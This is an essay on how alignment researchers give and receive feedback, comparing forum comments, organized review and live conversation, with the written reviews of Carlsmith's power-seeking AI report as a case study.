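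The best argument for accepting these drawbacks was that public discussion helps onlookers. Shah had moved one dispute to private messages, which he found much faster. But if researchers don't publish such a conversation, nobody else can follow it, ask a question or point out an error both sides have made. Students also lose an example of how experienced people disagree. A moderator added that private conversations do less to bring new people into the field. Shah agreed that this applied to his own conversation. He had published a summary because he doubted that even he would understand the messages two months later.

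If Shah's account is right, a newcomer will find it hard to interpret a lack of comments. A proposal that shares the audience's assumptions may get detailed criticism, while one that starts from different assumptions may get little, regardless of its quality. Criticism can mislead for the same reason. If a commenter rejects a training method because it would fail in an extremely powerful system, the newcomer should check whether the method was meant for such a system. Asking the commenter, "Would you still object if this were only for systems somewhat beyond today's?" should show whether they disagree about the method or its purpose.

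### When approval becomes the goal

A commenter in a later feedback thread about LessWrong described how the shared assumptions might reinforce themselves. If a field can't assess its research well, work may count as good because high-status researchers like it. Newcomers then gain status by producing that kind of work and holding the beliefs that go with it, and eventually they become the people whose approval counts. Nobody has to act dishonestly for this to happen, and the effect would be worse where junior researchers already keep their disagreements to themselves.

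The commenter drew on complaints by Alex Turner, an alignment researcher and frequent critic of the field. Turner thought the field had achieved very little on alignment before about 2022. He suspected that theorists used words such as "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" to protect their ideas from being tested. Several times, he had also seemed to persuade someone that one claim was true and that it implied a second, unpopular claim, but the person still rejected the second claim.

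Fear of an unpopular conclusion would explain that pattern, but so would an ordinary doubt that the person couldn't yet put into words. It is often sensible to suspect a hidden mistake in an argument that leads somewhere surprising. A student who has this doubt can try to name the step they trust least. If they can't name one after a week of thought, and notice that they would be embarrassed to defend the conclusion in public, Turner's explanation becomes more likely.

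As a remedy, the commenter proposed competitions in which judges compare two anonymous proposals, one safety problem at a time, and decide which handles each problem better. This would hide the authors' reputations and make the judges give separate verdicts instead of a general impression. It is also easier to decide which of two proposals handles a problem better than to decide whether either would work. But the judges would presumably be the same senior researchers, with the same assumptions. If winners gained status, as the commenter hoped, the competition could spread the judges' tastes more efficiently than the forum does now. Including judges who disagree about viewpoint X, and publishing their reasons, would reduce that risk.

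### Attempts at organized review

The Alignment Forum describes its voting system as a distributed form of peer review. Votes sort many posts quickly, but journal reviewers also have to write down what is wrong with a paper, and its author can revise it in response.

In 2021, adamShimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to give posts on the Forum something closer to that kind of attention. They chose a few posts and wrote long public reviews of them, including one of a research agenda by Abram Demski, an established researcher at MIRI. The project did not become a regular service that newcomers could apply to. Careful reviews of conceptual work take a long time, and the reviewers received little besides goodwill for writing them.

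LessWrong's annual review has lasted much longer. Users nominate posts that are at least a year old, write assessments of them and vote on which were most valuable. The delay helps because by then people know whether they have used an idea. But it also makes the review nearly useless as feedback for beginners, who need to hear about a mistake before they spend another year on it. Few people will remember to nominate a beginner's first post, either.

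The moderator who discussed access to the Forum had considered a queue in which every submission received a decision. Giving reasons for each decision would have required the two or three extra staff, and the moderator expected authors who received no reasons to feel angry and powerless. A training program could run a smaller version for its own students. Each student would post one argument and review two others, so everyone would receive two written critiques without any work from senior researchers. A mentor could then read only the points on which the two reviewers disagreed.

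## Written comments compared with live conversation

A reviewer who spends half an hour writing comments on a student's draft could spend that time talking to the student instead. Rohin Shah made a similar switch when he moved a dispute with Alex Turner from forum comments to private messages. The dispute was about impact measures, which penalize an AI system for having large side effects. Shah estimated that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster than they would have through the usual long comments.

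When asked why, he credited mainly the quick replies, and to a lesser extent the privacy and the short messages. It made no difference that nobody else was talking. In public comments, he felt he had to answer in depth and justify what he said. In private, he could make a claim in words that only Turner had to understand, and explain it only if Turner disagreed.

This estimate is one participant's impression of one exchange, which he called a more extreme example. Both men typed throughout, so it compares two kinds of writing and doesn't measure what speaking would have added. It presumably also leaves out the time he spent on the public summary that newcomers needed.

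### How people check that they understand each other

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives a general psychological explanation for this kind of difference. It describes grounding, the process by which two people come to believe that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for their current purpose. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. The man had spoken the whole question at the start, but he hadn't succeeded in asking it until she understood it.

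Listeners can give evidence that they understand by paying attention, saying "uh huh" or making a relevant reply. A relevant reply is usually more informative for a mentor, since a student may say "uh huh" after misunderstanding the point. The mentor and student may also set different standards for understanding. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who keeps testing whether his five-year-old understands a game after the child is satisfied that he does.

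People try to limit the combined effort it takes to understand each other. In conversation, a speaker can offer a half-formed description and let the listener correct it. This is often less work than finding the perfect words alone, but it depends on a quick reply. The table adapts Clark and Brennan's comparison of what different media allow.

| | Face to face | Telephone | Live typed chat | Email or letter |
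|---|---|---|---|---|
| See each other | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hear each other's tone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Get messages almost at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep turns in order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reread messages | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revise privately before sending | No | No | Partly | Yes |

Shah and Turner gained the third and fourth of these when they moved to private messages, which fits Shah's view that quick replies mattered most. Comments in the margin of a draft are much like email, except that each one sits beside the sentence it is about, so the author knows which sentence the reader means.

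When replies are slow, misunderstandings take longer to repair, so people word each message more carefully and put more into it. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, notes that people using email or letters tend to check understanding after larger chunks than they do in speech. Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a 1984 study by Philip Cohen, in which tutors used a telephone or keyboard to teach students to assemble a pump. On the telephone, a tutor would mention a small blue cap, wait for the student to find it, and then explain where it went. At the keyboard, tutors identified the part and gave the instruction in one message, so a student who picked up the wrong cap would have tried to fit it before anyone noticed.

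Writing has advantages too. A long silence in conversation can look like confusion or disapproval, but a mentor can spend an hour on one written sentence without anyone noticing. Clark and Brennan also suggest that complicated instructions and abstract arguments may be easier to read than to hear. Fox Tree and Clark (2013) point out that spoken feedback carries information beyond the words, but can make people discuss distractions such as noise near the computer.

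Tone is harder to judge in writing because the reader can't hear it. A student who reads "I don't see why this matters" can't tell whether the mentor is curious or dismissive. But hearing and seeing a mentor can make criticism more painful. Nate Soares's team found his visible despair discouraging, and written comments would have hidden some of it. In studies that Clark and Brennan cite, people preferred to reprimand someone face to face but to refuse an unreasonable request by telephone or letter. Working groups preferred meetings for reaching consensus and email for assigning tasks. These preferences don't show that people understood each other better in the medium they chose.

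The theory's evidence comes mostly from simpler situations than a dispute over alignment. Carletta (2002) observes in *Seeing eye to eye* that researchers have mainly studied how people establish common ground in face-to-face laboratory conversations between two people. Many of the tasks involve identifying shapes or parts, so the experimenter can easily tell when the listener has the wrong one. The theory gives good reason to expect more serious misunderstandings in written comments, but it can't predict how many a given draft will produce.

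To compare the two formats, researchers could give the same alignment draft to 40 reviewers, with half writing comments and half talking to the author for an equal time. The author would mark each objection to a claim the draft didn't make, and an independent reader would check those judgements. The researchers could also ask reviewers how harsh they had meant to be, and compare their answers with how harsh the author thought they were.

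### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith drafted a long report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. He divided the argument into premises, estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these estimates to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy asked for written reviews. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the ones that reviewers agreed to publish, with some replies from Carlsmith. An academic economist declined to make a review public.

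Nate Soares wrote one of the longest. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he put the chance of catastrophe at 77% or more. He objected to the way Carlsmith had divided the argument. If a cautious person gives each of several steps about a 50% chance, the answer depends mostly on how many steps there are:

Three steps: 0.5³ = 12.5%

Six steps: 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

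Soares then tested himself, and his probabilities multiplied to 77% for a three-premise version of the argument and 69% for the six-premise version. Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many separate things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought the skill was to divide an argument into as many steps as it really has, and to make anything that links the steps a separate premise.

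A reader can multiply those figures again, which would be hard for a listener to do during a conversation. The objection also reached people outside the exchange. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected reviews of the report from 21 superforecasters. According to the updated post, a new survey question referred them to Soares's comments and asked whether their multiplied estimate differed from the one they would have given directly. If Soares had made the point only on a call, someone would have had to remember it for two years for the survey to include it.

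Readers also noticed what the two men had passed over. One asked them both to say more about a short exchange on whether an AI might simply learn the goals its developers intended, because that question seemed to account for much of their disagreement. Another thought this was the wrong crux and that optimism about global coordination mattered more.

But Soares was often unsure what he was arguing against. Trying to explain why Carlsmith was less worried about alignment, he offered four guesses, then decided that Carlsmith was probably coming from a "different angle altogether". He invented two arguments that Carlsmith might accept and answered both. Carlsmith replied that the first was part of his thinking and the second was not a big part of it. He explained that he gave more weight than Soares to hopeful possibilities on many separate questions, and that these differences added up. In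 conversation, Soares could have asked for that explanation before answering an argument Carlsmith didn't rely on much. Soares himself wrote that "a bit of a back-and-forth" would be much easier.

Soares had three main disagreements with the report's substance, and a reader who summarized the comments for the Alignment Newsletter couldn't see how to make two of them more concrete. The published record is also incomplete, because it includes only Rob Bensinger's summaries of some of Soares's answers to Carlsmith. Soares had written these quickly and didn't want to tidy them up.

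One misreading can affect a whole review. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, argued in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) that competing AI systems would keep a dangerous one in check. He thought the case for catastrophe depended on one system suddenly becoming far more powerful than the rest, or on many systems deceiving people together. Carlsmith answered that people could lose power to many AI systems still competing with each other, much as chimpanzees have lost power to humans even though no single human rules the world.

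Aschenbrenner had already written the rest of his review, so Carlsmith had to make similar corrections in the parts on computing power and deception, where he wrote, "as ever, I'm not assuming that a single AI system takes over". The form had offered reviewers a call with Carlsmith while they were reading. A few minutes talking about this point would probably have changed several pages, though it would not have ended the disagreement. Carlsmith thought much of the disagreement was about how long people could stay competitive without AI systems they could trust, and the written exchange made that fairly clear.

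Daniel Kokotajlo spent several paragraphs of a reply to Carlsmith defending his forecast of when advanced AI would arrive before he noticed that Carlsmith gave it a 20% chance by 2030. Kokotajlo's own figure was 50%, and he decided that they had "relatively little to argue about", at least for making decisions. Carlsmith thought the difference could matter a good deal. In a conversation, they could have compared these numbers at the start. But writing gave Kokotajlo time to draw a graph that cleared up another point. Carlsmith admitted that he had read too quickly and misunderstood one of Kokotajlo's premises, and he corrected his reply.

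### One ambiguous word

Carlsmith's report depends on the idea that dangerous AI systems would make plans. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, asked what counted as planning, and the two discussed the question in the comments under the LessWrong copy of the reviews.

The main exchange took six messages, counting from the review. Garfinkel asked for clarity, and Carlsmith replied that even a simple neural network could in principle do what people do when they plan a trip. Garfinkel wrote that they still hadn't understood each other and compared two versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One version searches through possible moves before choosing, which he considered planning, while the other produces a move directly from its network. Kokotajlo asked whether a much larger network might learn to do the same kind of search internally. Garfinkel answered by distinguishing a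 strict sense of planning, in which a system can improve a decision by thinking for longer, from a looser one. In the sixth message, Carlsmith named the two senses "Joe-planning" and "Ben-planning".

Carlsmith counts a system as planning if it simulates what might happen and chooses partly on that basis. He suggested that Garfinkel also required the system to get better at a problem by having simulated it before, and asked whether that was right, but the thread ends without an answer. Carlsmith seems to have got Garfinkel's view slightly wrong, because Garfinkel's example of planning was AlphaGo's search for a good move, and AlphaGo can do that search without playing any better the next time it sees the same position. Part of the misunderstanding may therefore have remained after six careful messages.

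A made-up example shows how the time is spent. A student writes in a draft, "AI systems that don't plan won't seek power." The student uses "planning" to mean choosing actions by predicting their effects. The mentor uses the word in Garfinkel's strict sense, and comments that a network without search can't plan but could still seek power.

The student thinks the mentor is denying that power-seeking requires foresight, and adds a page to defend the idea. The mentor replies that the page is correct but that a network might have foresight without planning. The student asks how, and the mentor explains that such a network can't improve its decision by thinking longer. The student then replaces "don't plan" with "don't predict the effects of their actions". This takes six turns, so if each reply takes two days, the correction comes ten days after the first comment.

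In conversation, the mentor raises the same objection. The student asks whether the network might still predict what its actions would do. The mentor agrees that it might, but wouldn't call that planning, because more time wouldn't help. The student says they only meant prediction. The mentor suggests saying so, and the student changes the sentence. This also takes six turns, but they last about a minute and the student doesn't write an unnecessary page.

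The mentor could make the written version much shorter by commenting on both meanings at once: "If planning means predicting effects, I agree. If it means improving a decision by thinking longer, a network without search is a counterexample." The student could then fix the sentence in the second turn. But the mentor first has to notice that "planning" is ambiguous, which is hard for someone who has used the word in one sense for years.

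### Which to do first

It is unclear whether anyone has compared the two orders in alignment mentoring, so the following advice is inferred from the theory of grounding and the Carlsmith reviews.

Written comments should come first when the student wants to know whether the draft makes sense on its own. A mentor who has just heard the student explain what they mean by "planning" will read that meaning into the draft and may not notice that other readers won't. Writing first also lets the mentor list every serious objection before the conversation settles on one of them, and lets the student think about each before replying. The pair can then use their meeting for objections that the student doesn't understand or still rejects. Writing first doesn't remove the pressure to agree, since status affects written discussion too.

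Talking first makes more sense for an early outline, because the student can still easily change the question and the mentor avoids writing five pages about a claim the student never meant to make. But the student may drop an idea on the spot and never develop the argument for it. A student who writes a paragraph defending the idea before the meeting could return to that argument later.

For a nearly finished draft, the mentor could first send the student a one-sentence summary of its main claim and a list of any terms that seem unclear. If the summary is wrong, they talk before the mentor writes anything longer. If it is right, the mentor writes full comments, and they arrange a call about any comment that still confuses either of them after one reply. The call has to happen soon, which would have been difficult for the MIRI team that met with Soares one week in every six.

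After the call, the student should write down what changed and why, and send the note to the mentor. In the made-up example, the note might read, "We agree that a system could seek power without being able to think for longer, so I have removed the word 'plan'." If the note shows that the student has misunderstood the mentor again, the mentor can correct the mistake before the student revises the rest of the draft.
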